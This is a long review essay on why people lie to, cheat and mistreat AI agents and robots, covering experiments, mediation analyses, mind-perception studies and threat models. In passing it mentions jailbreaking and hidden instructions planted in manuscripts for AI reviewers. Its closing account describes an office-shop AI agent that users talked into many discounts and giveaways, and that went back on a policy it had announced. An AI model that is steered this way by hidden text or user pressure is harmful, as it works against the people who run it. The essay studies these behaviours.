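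It also helps to ask whether the person went further than their reason required. An employee who wonders whether an office AI assistant reveals salaries can ask for their own instead of a colleague's. A passenger who says they are testing the airline's checks can withdraw their claim before the money arrives. Lin objected to the hidden instructions in manuscripts on the ground that they went further than the reason given for them required.

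These criteria separate sincere people from insincere ones, but a sincere person can still do harm. A sincere reason also may not last. A customer might ask a refund bot for something absurd out of curiosity, discover that it will pay, and then keep the money, which curiosity doesn't explain.

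## Which explanation fits the experiments best

In many experiments, people treat AI systems worse than they treat other people. All four explanations predict this, but they make different predictions about what would make users behave better. Researchers can test them by changing one thing at a time, such as whether an employee is watching, and seeing whether people cheat the AI system less.

| What the researcher does | If users excuse a wrong | If users see no victim | If users feel that no one is judging them | If users see nothing wrong |
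|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks users to imagine the guilt they would feel | Less cheating, unless the excuse still works | Little change, unless they think of a victim | Little change | No change |
| Gives users an excuse | More cheating | Little change | Little change | No change |
| Has someone watch who can disapprove but not intervene | Little change | Little change | Less cheating | Little change |
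| Warns users that an audit will find false claims | Less cheating | Less cheating | Less cheating | Less cheating |
| Makes the AI system seem able to feel | Less cheating, if "it's only a bot" was the excuse | Less cheating | Little change, unless it also seems able to disapprove | No change |

An audit can't separate the explanations, because even someone with a clear conscience would rather not have to pay the money back.

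### A discount given by mistake

Espartel and colleagues followed their lost-suitcase pilot study with three experiments that compared some of these explanations. The pilot had shown that people expected Sam to claim more from an AI agent than from a human, but it hadn't shown why. Participants had also read that a friend of Sam's claimed double his own loss from the same company and received the full amount, which may have made overclaiming look normal in both conditions.

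*Understanding the impact of technology interaction on dysfunctional consumer behavior* (Rohden and Espartel, 2025), an earlier conference paper, reports data from the same 94 people and a second suitcase study that the 2026 article leaves out. In the second study, 178 people said what Sam would claim and what they would claim themselves. The average claim for Sam was €934 with a human and €983 with an AI agent, and the average for themselves was €691 and €759. Neither difference was statistically significant, although a mediation analysis pointed to perceived social judgment.

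In Study 1 of the 2026 article, 128 people imagined buying a £1,000 laptop with a 10% voucher. The agent in the shop's chat took off 30% by mistake, so they paid £700 instead of £900. For some people the agent was an employee called Alex, and for others it was a chatbot called TechNow Assistant. They rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed with statements such as "I would keep the extra £200". The average rating was 5.41 with the chatbot and 4.74 with Alex, a difference that only just reached significance (p = 0.048).

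The two agents differed in more than whether they were human. Alex answered personally and apologised for the trouble with the voucher, while the chatbot followed "its automated protocol". People may have wanted to repay Alex's courtesy, or to keep Alex out of trouble. The score also combines what people would do with whether they think it acceptable, because one of the statements was that keeping the money would be acceptable. The study therefore can't test whether people keep the money because they see nothing wrong with it. Nobody in the scenario lies to the agent either, so the study is more about keeping quiet about an error than about manipulation.

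### What the mediation analysis shows

Espartel and colleagues explain the gap by perceived social judgment, using a calculation with two steps. People who dealt with the chatbot scored 0.65 points lower on perceived judgment than people who dealt with Alex. Among people with the same kind of agent, each extra point of perceived judgment went with an intention to keep the money that was 0.54 points lower. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect, the part of the gap that runs through judgment:

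−0.65 × −0.54 = 0.35

The rest of the 0.67 gap between the two averages, called the direct effect, was 0.31, so perceived judgment accounts for a little over half of the gap. Espartel and colleagues write that perceived judgment "fully accounts" for the gap, because the direct effect was not significantly different from zero. But the estimate is so imprecise that the true direct effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9, which is more than the whole gap.

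The bigger problem, which also affects the servant and partner experiments, is that the researchers controlled which agent people met but not how judged they felt. Conscientious people may both worry about making a bad impression and return money that isn't theirs, which would produce the 0.54 even if the worry had no effect on what they did. Or people may first decide to keep the money and then say on the questionnaire that they don't care what the agent thinks.

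Lower guilt could also be the cause. Espartel and colleagues list anticipatory guilt among the explanations they rule out, but their questionnaire has no questions about guilt. Elsewhere they suggest that lower guilt and moral disengagement may result from the lack of a judge. That seems to fit their data better, and it would make these explanations parts of one process rather than alternatives.

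The usual way to test a proposed mediator is to change it and see whether behaviour changes too, but this can be difficult. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) proposed that people responded differently to humans and AI systems because they suspected humans more of ulterior motives. It tested this by trying to make participants equally suspicious of both. Their suspicion changed, but they still suspected humans more, so the test could not show what would happen if the difference disappeared.

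### Audits and excuses

Study 2 gave 241 people a scenario with the same laptop and discount. Some read that the shop did not audit its discounts, and others read that a weekly audit would detect any mistake. People again had stronger intentions to keep the money when dealing with the chatbot (6.56) than when dealing with Alex (5.87), and the gap was about the same whether or not they expected an audit.

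The conclusion that detectability limits the effect of dealing with an AI agent comes from an analysis that also included moral identity. The path through perceived judgment was strongest among people with a weak moral identity who expected no audit. The 95% confidence interval for this combined effect ran from −0.58 to −0.01, which only just excludes zero, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

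Study 2 also tested moral disengagement and found no significant indirect effect (estimate 0.12, interval −0.059 to 0.294). Moral disengagement may therefore explain none of the gap, but the study doesn't rule out an effect as large as 0.29, which is more than the 0.16 that Espartel and colleagues report for judgment.

The scale made an effect hard to find. It had only three statements, and short scales tend to measure less precisely. Two of the statements are about blaming the company for its own mistake, the third is about blaming other people's influence, and none mentions AI. A customer can blame the company as easily when Alex makes the mistake as when the chatbot does, so there is little reason to expect the chatbot to change the answers, even if many people do tell themselves that it's only a bot. *Unethical Consumer Behavior Following Artificial Intelligence Agent Encounters*, which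 compared servant and partner agents, did find support for moral disengagement.

In Study 2, the steps through judgment are −0.85 and −0.47, which multiply to 0.40, yet the article gives the indirect effect as 0.16. The software probably reported a standardised figure, since dividing 0.40 by the standard deviation of the intention scores, about 2.5, gives 0.16. The article doesn't make clear whether the indirect effect through moral disengagement, 0.12, is standardised too. If it is, it is three quarters the size of the effect through judgment, but if it isn't, the effect through judgment is more than three times as large.

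The other oddity, which is harder to explain, is that the standard deviations are too large for the seven-point scale Espartel and colleagues describe. For the chatbot, the average is 6.56 and the standard deviation is 2.53, but answers between 1 and 7 with that average can't have a standard deviation above about 1.56. For Alex, the average is 5.87 and the standard deviation is 2.44, where the limit is about 2.35. The reported averages, standard deviations and significance test agree with one another, so a single typing error is unlikely. Perhaps the researchers used a longer scale in this study or scored the answers differently. Under either explanation, the direction of the result would hold, but nobody can compare its size with Study 1 until they clear this up.

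### Trying to make people feel judged

In Study 3, Espartel and colleagues tried to directly change how judged people felt. Before reading about the laptop, about half of the 196 participants wrote about a time they had worried about being judged. The others described a typical day. If reminders of judgment restore the restraint people lose with a chatbot, those who wrote about being judged should have felt more judged by the chatbot and been less willing to keep the money.

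| Average perceived judgment, from 1 to 7 | After describing a typical day | After describing being judged |
|---|---|---|
| By Alex | 3.16 | 3.07 |
| By the chatbot | 1.65 | 1.41 |

Espartel and colleagues conclude that feeling judged depends on whether the agent seems able to judge, and that reminders can't create that impression. That may be true, but the writing task also failed to make people feel more judged by Alex, who is plainly able to judge. A simpler reading is that remembering an awkward moment has little effect on how people feel about a shop assistant. We therefore learn little from the experiment about what would happen if people did feel judged by a chatbot.

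The study did replicate the finding that people feel less judged by a chatbot. Even for Alex, ratings of how judged people felt were below the middle of the scale, so most people can't have been very worried about what Alex thought of them.

Participants also had to choose between keeping the £200 and reporting the mistake. The type of agent did not significantly affect this choice (p = 0.429). The estimated odds of keeping the money were 1.37 times as high with the chatbot, but the true ratio could plausibly be anything from about 0.6 to 3. On the rating scale, the gap was in the expected direction but narrowly missed significance (4.94 with the chatbot and 4.46 with Alex, p = 0.070). Espartel and colleagues say they designed the study to test the writing task, not to replicate the basic gap, which they regard as established by their earlier studies.

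The p-values for the gap in the pilot, Study 1 and Study 2 were 0.042, 0.048 and 0.034, all just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If the gap were large and the studies big enough to find it reliably, most of these values should be much smaller. Luck can produce such a run, but the article also does not include a study of 178 people that found no significant gap. The gap is probably real, since other teams have found it too, but it seems to be small in scenarios like these.

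### What the wider literature adds

Most teams have tested the explanation they favoured. Espartel and colleagues list eight earlier papers on unethical behaviour towards AI systems and robots. Four tested anticipatory guilt as a mediator, one tested social judgment and one tested moral disengagement. Only one lists mind perception among the variables it measured. A team that tests only guilt can't tell whether a rival explanation would have explained the results equally well.

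A meta-analysis by Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, gives a better idea of the size of the gap. It combined 146 studies in which people dealt with either a human or an artificial agent that performed equally well. Eight of these studies measured moral engagement, a category that covers moral acts, intentions and feelings of guilt. It was lower with artificial agents by 0.38 standard deviations (interval 0.27 to 0.48), which means that about 65% of people dealing with a human would score above the average for people dealing with a machine.

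That is good evidence that the gap exists, and the results of the eight studies were very similar. But because the measure combines guilt with behaviour, it can't show which explanation is right. Zhou and colleagues did not check this finding for missing unfavourable results, because they ran that check only where they had at least ten studies. They searched for studies in February 2024, and none of the included studies used generative AI.

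Another of their results counts somewhat against the judgment view. If people feel less judged by software, they should tell it more about themselves, but across nine studies they disclosed about as much to artificial agents as to humans. But the studies covered personal information in general, and fear of judgment should matter mainly for embarrassing facts.

Imagined scenarios may exaggerate how differently people treat machines. Zhou and colleagues found that people held artificial agents much less responsible than humans when they only imagined an interaction, but the difference was small and not significant in real-time laboratory studies. They didn't test whether moral engagement follows the same pattern. Someone imagining a laptop purchase may answer according to how they think people treat bots, and wouldn't lose £200 by answering honestly.

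Experiments with real money avoid this problem, but not all of them separate the explanations. In the Trust game, a human partner who loses money is a victim and can also think badly of the player, so the low cooperation with AI agents fits either explanation. The Zurich coin-toss experiment by Maréchal and colleagues is more informative, because students cheated more when they reported to a machine even though the researchers paid for the lies in both conditions. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* cites a later experiment by Biener and Waeber, who also found that people reported random draws more honestly to a human than to a chatbot.

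The main experiment in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* points the other way. Each of 170 students drew a numbered card in private and typed the number into a computer. One student in each session won €15 for every point they reported, but a check could cut the payment if they had lied. The researchers had put a 2 on nearly every card, so they could tell who was lying. When students knew the rules of the check and the odds of detection were the same, 47.9% cheated if a human would carry it out and 48.7% if a machine would.

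If a human judge restrains people, a human auditor should have had some effect. But these two groups had only 48 and 41 students, so the true difference could easily be 20 percentage points in either direction. Also, only the winner met the auditor, so most students had little reason to worry about anyone's opinion.

The result changed when the researchers kept the rules secret. 
With a machine auditor, 47.4% claimed the maximum, compared with 20.9% with a human one, although the share who cheated at all still didn't differ significantly. Shop scenarios usually don't explain how an agent checks what customers tell it, so some of the gap in those studies may come from guesses about what a machine will detect. However, several teams measured detectability and found that it didn't explain their results.

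For small lies and silences that cost a company money, I trust the Zurich experiment more than any of the mediation analyses, and it favours the judgment view.

 Excuses have had no comparable test, so their weaker support partly reflects how little researchers have looked for them.

These findings don't transfer easily to jailbreaking. The shop scenarios involve a sum of money, a company that loses it and an honest answer that everyone recognises, all of which may be absent when a user rewords a refused request. Experiments in which people ask an AI system to cheat for them are somewhat closer, but those participants weren't trying to get past a refusal. Interviews and surveys of users are still better evidence about jailbreaking than the experiments, and they mostly suggest that users act out of curiosity and don't feel guilty.

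### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would use real money, give people a chance to lie, and remove one possible cause of the gap at a time. Each participant would receive a private number from 1 to 6 and claim £2 per point in a typed chat. As in the auditor experiment, nearly everyone would get a 2, so the researchers could count the lies. Half the participants would deal with a human clerk and half with an AI agent, both using the same script. The researchers would promise to pay every participant's claim in full and never ask for money back.

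Both halves would then split into four versions, making eight groups:

| Version | What participants learn before they claim | Explanation that predicts a smaller gap between AI and clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing more | None |
| Victim | Any money they overclaim comes out of another participant's payment | Users see no victim |
| Observer | A stranger is watching the chat and knows their number, but can't affect the payment | Users feel that no one is judging them |
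| No excuse | They first confirm that the researchers have treated them fairly and that a false claim is a lie whoever handles it | Users excuse a wrong |

Suppose that in the plain version, 35% of participants overclaim from the AI agent and 20% from the clerk. If the judgment view is right, adding an observer should bring the 35% down to about the clerk's level, while the other versions should leave most of the gap in place. If the lack of a victim matters most, the gap should close when another participant stands to lose money. If two versions each close part of the gap, both causes are probably at work.

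To test whether people see nothing wrong with cheating the AI agent, the researchers would ask a separate group, with no money at stake, how wrong it is to overclaim from the clerk and from the AI agent. If this group condemns overclaiming from the clerk but accepts it from the AI agent, the participants who cheat the AI agent may share that view. If it condemns both equally, that explanation becomes less likely. The group's answers would also help interpret the no-excuse version, because the statement that a false claim is a lie could change the minds of people who sincerely thought otherwise.

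The researchers would have to choose stakes that still tempt a fair number of people in every group. If the observer frightened everyone into honesty, the gap would close because nobody was lying to the clerk either, and the result would be hard to interpret.

They would also need many more participants than these studies usually have. Given the percentages above, they would need about 250 people per group, or 2,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that one version closes the gap completely. Each group would be slightly larger than the entire sample in Espartel and colleagues' Study 2. Detecting a version that closes only half the gap would take roughly four times as many people.

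## Whether people treat an AI better when it seems to have a mind

If people mistreat AI systems because they see no mind in them, they should treat a system better when it seems to have one. Most experiments on this question used robots and measured insults, punishments and attitudes rather than lies, so the results apply more directly to someone who abuses or threatens a chatbot than to the passenger with the lost suitcase.

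### Insulting and punishing robots

In *Mindless Robots get Bullied*, Keijsers and Bartneck (2018) measured how aggressively people replied to a virtual robot. They varied how human-like the robot was. They also primed some participants to feel powerful, because earlier research had found that power leads people to see less mind in other people.

Participants who attributed less mind to the robot gave more aggressive replies. But the robot's human-likeness did not predict aggression, and feeling powerful did not make people see less mind in it. Contrary to expectation, people primed with power were less abusive towards the less human-like robot.

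This evidence for the perceived mindlessness theory is therefore only correlational. The priming could have tested whether aggression rises when perceived mind falls, but it didn't lower perceived mind, so the theory is untested rather than refuted.

The same group then ran a learning task with 217 people, of whom 143 saw an animated robot online and 74 sat at a table with a real one, a humanoid about 60 cm tall. The robot guessed the emotions on faces in photographs and was sometimes wrong. Participants responded by setting its energy supply from 0 to 100, and a low setting dimmed its lights and slurred its speech. Some participants acted as teachers, who decided on the right answer, and others as assistants, who had to accept the researchers' answer. Some participants also watched a video that ended with warnings about robots, such as that they might replace workers.

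Afterwards, participants rated how much of a mind the robot seemed to have. The table shows the estimated difference in how much energy people allowed the robot after a mistake, between someone who gave the highest possible rating and someone who saw no mind in it.

| Participant's role | Without the warnings | With the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 40 points more | 28 points less |
| Teacher | 13 points less | No difference |

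People who saw more mind in the robot treated it more kindly in only one of the four groups. Assistants who had seen the warnings treated it more harshly the more mind they saw in it, perhaps because an intelligent robot is more worrying if robots are a threat. But the video did not make people report feeling more threatened, so it is unclear why it changed their behaviour. Several of these results were also close to the threshold for statistical significance, so the exact pattern may not replicate.

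People generally punished the real robot less than the animated one. The difference may have little to do with the robot's physical body, because the people who met it came from a university campus in New Zealand, while the online participants were nearly all Americans and about twelve years older on average.

### Telling people that a robot has a mind

In *Pay Them No Mind*, Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel (2021) varied perceived mind more directly by introducing the same robot in two ways. Some participants read that it was "programmed to appear to be a social being" and had not felt excited or nervous about its first experiment. Others read that it had "his very own personality", was proud of its past demonstrations and got upset when people mistreated it.

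In the first experiment, 193 people read about someone mistreating the robot, for instance by insulting it or by switching it off after it had asked to stay in sleep mode. People who had read that the robot had a mind condemned the mistreatment more, with an average score of 3.27 out of 7, compared with 2.96 among the others. The difference was small but statistically significant.

In the second, 67 people spent ten minutes with Vector, a palm-sized robot. Their instructions included calling it a bad robot and shaking it upside down. People who had read that Vector had a mind again condemned such treatment more than the others did (3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.57).

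Participants also chose one of four reviews of Vector for the laboratory to display beside it at an open day. All four were positive, but two were condescending. Reading that Vector had a mind did not significantly affect whether people chose a condescending review. In an unplanned analysis, people who chose a condescending review condemned mistreatment more than the others did.

This is weak evidence that perceived mind makes no difference to behaviour. With about 33 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 50% to 85% in the share choosing a condescending review. Keijsers and colleagues also acknowledge that people who chose such a review may not have meant to humiliate Vector.

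The introductions may not have been very convincing either. When the researchers tested them on 51 other people, the robot's average score for mind was 1.90 out of 5 with the first introduction and 2.64 with the second, which said it had feelings. Both averages are below the middle of the scale.

Other studies that Keijsers and colleagues review give mixed results. People hesitated longer before switching off a robot that had been both intelligent and agreeable. They were also less likely to insist that a robot knock down a tower it had just built if the robot protested emotionally. In another experiment, however, a robot's objection to being switched off had more effect when the robot had not behaved sociably beforehand. Researchers also interviewed children who had abused a robot in a shopping mall. Most of them saw the robot as human-like, and about half thought it could perceive its surroundings.

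### How a correlation can survive when the manipulation fails

People who see less mind in a robot may be ruder to it even if persuading them that it has a mind would not make them politer. For example, temperament may influence both how much mind people see in a robot and how they treat it.

A correlation between perceived mind and better treatment does not show that raising perceived mind would improve treatment. Suppose half the participants in an experiment are patient people who rate a robot's mind at 60 out of 100 and insult it once. The other half are impatient, rate its mind at 30 and insult it five times. Lower ratings then go with more insults. Now suppose a new introduction to the robot raises everyone's rating by ten points without changing their patience. The correlation is as strong as before, but both groups still insult the robot as often as they did.

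How people treat a robot may also affect how much mind they see in it. Someone who has just punished a robot may decide that it can't feel much, which would be dehumanisation in Bandura's sense. In the learning task, participants rated the robot's mind only after punishing it, so their ratings may partly be a reaction to the punishment. Onlookers may instead see more mind in a robot that has been harmed. The title of Küster and Swiderska's 2020 paper, *Seeing the mind of robots*, includes the claim that "harm augments mind perception". PsyPost's *People attribute minds to robots and corpses that are targets of harm* describes an earlier experiment in which people attributed more mind to a robot called George after reading that a scientist had stabbed it with a scalpel.

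Perceived mind may also restrain people in a way the experiments missed. A written introduction may change what people say about a robot without changing how it strikes them when it is chirping on the table. *Pay Them No Mind* can't rule this out, because the introductions raised the robot's scores only a little and few people met Vector.

### Judging other people's treatment of a machine

People's moral judgments are easier to study than their misconduct. In *The morality of abusing a robot*, Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) used a spoof video in which engineers torment a humanoid robot until it fights back. The company that made the video had replaced a human actor with a computer-generated robot, and it also supplied the original footage. Some participants watched clips with the robot and others watched clips with the actor, so both groups saw the same actions.

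The 127 people in the main analysis rated 14 clips of abuse, from insults to a shooting, on a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (required). The abuse averaged 2.40 when the victim was human and 2.53 when it was a robot, not a significant difference. When the victim fought back, viewers rated the robot's retaliation clearly lower than the human's (2.99 versus 3.74) and thought the robot's actions were more abusive.

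Bartneck and Keijsers suggest that people may think a robot deserves protection from harm but has less right than a human to defend itself. They argue that viewers rated abuse of the robot and the human similarly because the robot seemed human-like. But viewers who saw it that way might also be expected to accept it fighting back. Perhaps viewers were condemning the engineers' cruelty, regardless of the victim.

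Excluding some participants may also have made the results more favorable to the robot. Bartneck and Keijsers left out 39 people who had seen the video before or found the clips unrealistic, and these people tended to see less mind in animals and nature. With them included, the averages were 2.41 for the human and 2.61 for the robot, and the difference was still not significant (p = 0.076).

### Autonomy and sentience

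More recent experiments separate two things people might mean by a mind. For *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) described an invented AI assistant called Corion to 2,702 US adults across four experiments. In the first, Corion either could or could not switch itself on, act independently and change its own goals. In the second, it either had moods and sensations, such as intense pleasure at a cool breeze, or felt nothing. These descriptions correspond roughly to agency and experience.

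The table gives the effect of each description in standard deviations.

| Reaction | Corion is autonomous | Corion is sentient |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing a mind in Corion | 1.47 | 2.14 |
| Thinking that people should treat AIs well | 0.44 | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Thinking that fairness applies to AIs | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Thinking that AI may be harmful | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Supporting bans on advanced AI | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.30 |

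The descriptions greatly changed how much mind people saw in Corion, but had only a modest effect on their moral concern for AIs in general. If concern for a particular chatbot responds in the same way, a company would have to make its chatbot seem to have far more of a mind to make users slightly more considerate. Pauketat and colleagues measured attitudes, though, and gave participants no opportunity to mistreat Corion.

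Beliefs about Corion's autonomy and sentience were also difficult to change separately. On a 100-point scale, the autonomous Corion scored about 30 points higher for sentience than the non-autonomous version, and the sentient Corion scored about 37 points higher for autonomy than the version that felt nothing.

The third and fourth experiments reduced this problem by telling every participant about both capacities. Autonomy again made AI seem more harmful, but sentience no longer did. Both capacities increased moral concern. Sentience had the larger effect, though only slightly in the fourth experiment. In that experiment, the largest of the four, people had the least moral concern after reading about a Corion with neither capacity. Reading about a Corion with both did not produce significantly more concern than reading about one with only one.

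### Blaming the machine

People can also shift blame onto a system that seems to have a mind. If a customer talks a bot into an undeserved refund, the excuse that the bot approved it sounds more convincing if the bot seems to have understood what it was approving.

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, asked people about AI systems that had done something wrong, such as showing violent videos to a small child. In the first of three studies, 180 participants divided responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. On average, they gave the AI only about 8%. Participants who rated the AI's mind one point higher on a seven-point scale tended to assign about four percentage points more responsibility to the AI and about three fewer to the company.

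In the other two studies, Joo gave some participants a more human description of the AI. One version described it as a tall 30-year-old who had a dog and loved *Star Wars*. This raised the AI's average fault rating from 2.36 to 3.03 out of 7. But participants in that study rated each party's fault separately, and they did not blame the company less. If anything, they blamed it slightly more.

In the third study, 101 people again had to divide 100% of the responsibility. The more human AI received 10.2% instead of 5.8%, and the company received 23.2% instead of 29.5%. Joo used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and neither result would have been significant in an ordinary two-sided test. Blame on the company also fell only in the studies where any blame given to the AI had to be taken from someone else. The evidence therefore gives fairly good support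 to the idea that people blame an AI more when it seems to have a mind, but not to the idea that they blame the humans less.

Joo's participants judged other people's systems, whereas a manipulator would be excusing their own conduct. *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023) comes closer to that situation. In three preregistered studies with 1,259 people, participants held an AI responsible for their own transgressions but not for other people's. If an AI that seems to have a mind is easier to blame, a more human-like bot could give dishonest customers a better excuse. To test this, researchers would need to measure whether customers lie more when that excuse is available.

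### Frustration and threat

Human-like chatbots can also frustrate people more. According to Brendel, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2023), in *The Paradoxical Role of Humanness in Aggression Toward Conversational Agents*, about 10% of users are aggressive towards such systems, for instance swearing at them when they make mistakes. In an experiment with 201 people, a human-like agent and a less human-like one both made a series of errors. The more human an agent seemed, the more its errors frustrated people. But people were also more satisfied with the service of an agent that seemed human, which reduced their frustration. Those who did become frustrated with such an agent were less likely to use highly offensive words.

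Xi, Yu and Ji (2024), in *Enhancing or impeding?*, surveyed 1,000 chatbot users in China and found that those who saw chatbots as empathetic and moral felt a greater threat to their identity, which was associated with more aggression. Seeing chatbots as competent and rational was associated with less threat and less aggression. This seems to conflict with Pauketat and colleagues' finding that autonomy makes AI more threatening than sentience does, but they asked whether AI might harm people, not whether it threatens their identity. A chatbot that comforts its users may seem harmless and still make them wonder what is special about being human. Xi and colleagues surveyed people only once, so hostile users may also have described chatbots differently because they were already hostile.

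Neither study measured manipulation. Someone who swears at a chatbot usually gains nothing by it, and a customer who dislikes a bot may just close the chat window. Hostility could still make manipulation easier to excuse, just as a grievance against "lazy reviewers" helped authors justify hidden instructions.

An apparent mind may also encourage people to use emotional pressure. Keijsers and colleagues point out that bullying requires a victim whom the bully can intimidate or humiliate. Similarly, a user who thinks that a booking assistant can feel pity has more reason to invent a sick relative than one who thinks the assistant is just a form with a chat window.

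### Users who want to free an AI

A few users may try to get a model to break its rules because they care about it. Someone who has talked to a companion chatbot every night for a year might believe that it has feelings, that the company's filters stop it from expressing them, and that a jailbreak would rescue it. Making the chatbot seem more able to feel would then lead such users to manipulate it more. Guilt would not deter them, because they would feel worse about leaving the chatbot as it was.

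There is little evidence that this is common. The best-known person to act on a similar belief is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who said publicly in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and that he had invited a lawyer to talk to it. Google later dismissed him. Lemoine held the belief, but he argued his case openly and did not have to manipulate the chatbot to do so.

The motive seems to have been rare among ordinary users in 2024. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, nobody who had tried to get round a refusal wrote it in as a reason. But the survey didn't list it as an answer, and users of companion apps might answer differently because they may be more attached to a particular character.

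The experiments with Corion don't settle the matter either. People felt somewhat more concern for AIs after reading about one that could feel or act for itself, but concern might lead one person to be polite to a chatbot and another to try to remove its restrictions. It would help to ask people who have tried to get round an AI companion's filter whether they thought they were doing it for themselves or for the companion.

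### Which part of a mind restrains people

The belief that a machine can feel is the most plausible restraint on cruelty toward it. People condemn mistreatment more after reading that a robot can feel, which fits Gray and colleagues' finding that judgments about harming something depend on whether it can suffer. But the descriptions in *Pay Them No Mind* gave the robot thoughts as well as feelings, so feelings alone may not explain the effect. Nobody has shown convincingly that believing a machine can feel makes people treat it better when they could gain by treating it badly.

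Lying to a chatbot about money would hardly hurt it even if it could feel. The Zurich coin-toss results suggest that people are more likely to be restrained by the sense that the system understands the lie and thinks less of them for it. A system must seem to have some agency to give that impression, but perceived agency in general is a poor guide to whether people will be honest. An AI can seem able to choose its own goals without seeming to care whether a customer is honest, and seeming autonomous also makes AI more threatening.

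An experiment could separate the effects of perceived experience and perceived judgment by having everyone chat with the same AI agent and changing only its description. Researchers would describe the agent as either having feelings or not, and as either forming opinions of the people it talks to or not, which makes four versions. Each participant could earn money by lying to the agent and, separately, by sending it a threatening message instead of a polite one. If perceived experience restrains cruelty, people should send fewer threats when the agent is described as having feelings. If perceived judgment restrains lying, they should lie less when it is described as forming opinions, whether or not it is also described as having feelings.

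The researchers would first need to check, with a separate group of participants, that each description changes the intended belief and has little effect on the other. They should also ask at least some participants what they believe before those participants have lied or made a threat, so that the answers can't be excuses for what they have just done.

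## What users' motives add to a threat model

A company that runs a refund bot mostly wants to know how much dishonest customers will cost it and what would reduce the loss. Security engineers use a threat model to answer this, a structured account of who might attack a system, why, by what means, and how much money and effort it would take. Users' beliefs about machines belong in the threat model only if they change those estimates.

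### Building the model

For the airline's claims bot, an engineer would start with the assets, meaning whatever is worth protecting, such as the compensation budget and passengers' personal data. The next step is to list the people who might go after them, what each wants and what each is able to do. A passenger can only send the bot messages and documents, while an employee might be able to change its instructions. The engineer then estimates how often each kind of person would try, how often they would succeed and what a success would cost. For losses of money, the estimates combine like this:

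expected loss = people who try × attempts each × share that succeed × cost of a success

If 2,000 passengers a year each send one inflated claim, and the bot pays 80% of those claims at an average of £100 too much, the expected annual loss is 2,000 × 1 × 0.8 × £100, or £160,000. This is an average over many possible years, so it is more useful for frequent small losses than for rare disasters.

Users' motives mainly affect how many people try to manipulate a system and how often, while weaknesses in the software mainly affect the share of attempts that succeed. Motives can also affect the size of a lie, since people who want to look honest keep their lies believable. If customers lie more readily to a bot because they don't feel judged, replacing clerks with a bot raises the number of attempts, even if the bot is just as hard to fool as the clerks were.

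### Ordinary users in the NIST and MITRE frameworks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely used classification of attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. A goal here is the property of the system that the attacker wants to violate. With generative AI, an attacker may want to interrupt the service, make the system work against its intended purpose, obtain private information or get round restrictions on what it produces. Attacks by ordinary users come under "direct prompting attacks", in which the attacker is the system's primary user.

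This classification leaves out users' motives. A novelist who rewords a request for a gory scene and someone who wants help with a weapon both count as getting around a restriction. A passenger who pads a claim and a criminal gang both count as making the bot work against its purpose. Ignoring motives makes sense for someone who has to fix the software, because the same fix may work whatever the motive. But Vassilev and colleagues define risk by how far an event threatens something as well as how severe the result would be, and nobody can estimate the first without some idea of how many people will try.

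*ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, comes closer to including motives. Its entries describe what "the adversary" is trying to do, such as gain access or steal data. In July 2026, MITRE added advice that teams testing AI systems should define the adversary's objectives, access, knowledge, capabilities, resources and constraints, and rank threats by likelihood and severity. A conscience could count as a constraint, though the advice doesn't mention it. The word "adversary" may also lead a company to picture a hacker and overlook the customer who exaggerates one claim a year.

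### The case for ignoring motives

An engineer could argue that users' motives don't belong in a threat model. A system on the internet has to withstand its most capable attacker, and whatever stops that person should also stop a casual user. Professional criminals are also unlikely to be deterred by software that seems to have a mind or feelings. MITRE records two people who fooled a facial recognition system to get into a Shanghai tax service and collected $77 million by fraud. It also records a man who filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California, used other people's details to get past an automated identity check, and received at least $3.4 million.

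Software can't detect a user's motives. A curious tester and a fraudster can send the same message, and the bot has to respond to the message. Users' average skill doesn't matter much, because one capable attacker can publish a method for thousands of others to copy. A spending limit is a more reliable defence than guilt because it applies to everyone, whether or not they feel guilty. But Vassilev and colleagues warn that "motivated and well-resourced attackers" can get round one kind of technical defence, the query limits meant to stop people copying a model.

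I find this argument convincing where a single success would be a disaster. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer has to plan for the rare person who wants to make one, even if nearly everyone who asks is only curious.

### Why honest customers can cost more

A claims bot is different because part of its weakness is deliberate. The airline accepts smaller claims without proof because checking every receipt would cost money and annoy honest passengers, so someone can pad a claim without breaking through any defence. The airline could stop this by demanding proof from everybody, but it would lose the benefit of trusting honest passengers.

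The cost of such a policy depends mainly on how many people abuse it. Guilt probably stops many customers, who far outnumber professional criminals, though it may never have stopped the criminals. If customers feel less guilt or fear of disapproval with a bot, those who would have been honest with a clerk may each take a little. They are also harder to screen out than criminals, because they have real accounts, real orders and no history of fraud.

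This reply is only as strong as the evidence that people behave worse towards bots than towards humans, and much of that evidence consists of modest differences in imagined scenarios. Even a modest difference can be expensive, though, for a company with enough customers.

### Anthropic's office shop

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let one of its models run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic ran the project with Andon Labs, which tests AI agents. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. Nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees, who "immediately tried to get it to misbehave", according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*.

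The agent refused to sell sensitive items or explain how to make harmful substances, but it was much worse at protecting its money. Employees talked it into many discounts, and it gave away goods ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube, a small, very heavy block of metal that had become an office craze. When one employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount in a shop whose customers were nearly all staff, the agent announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

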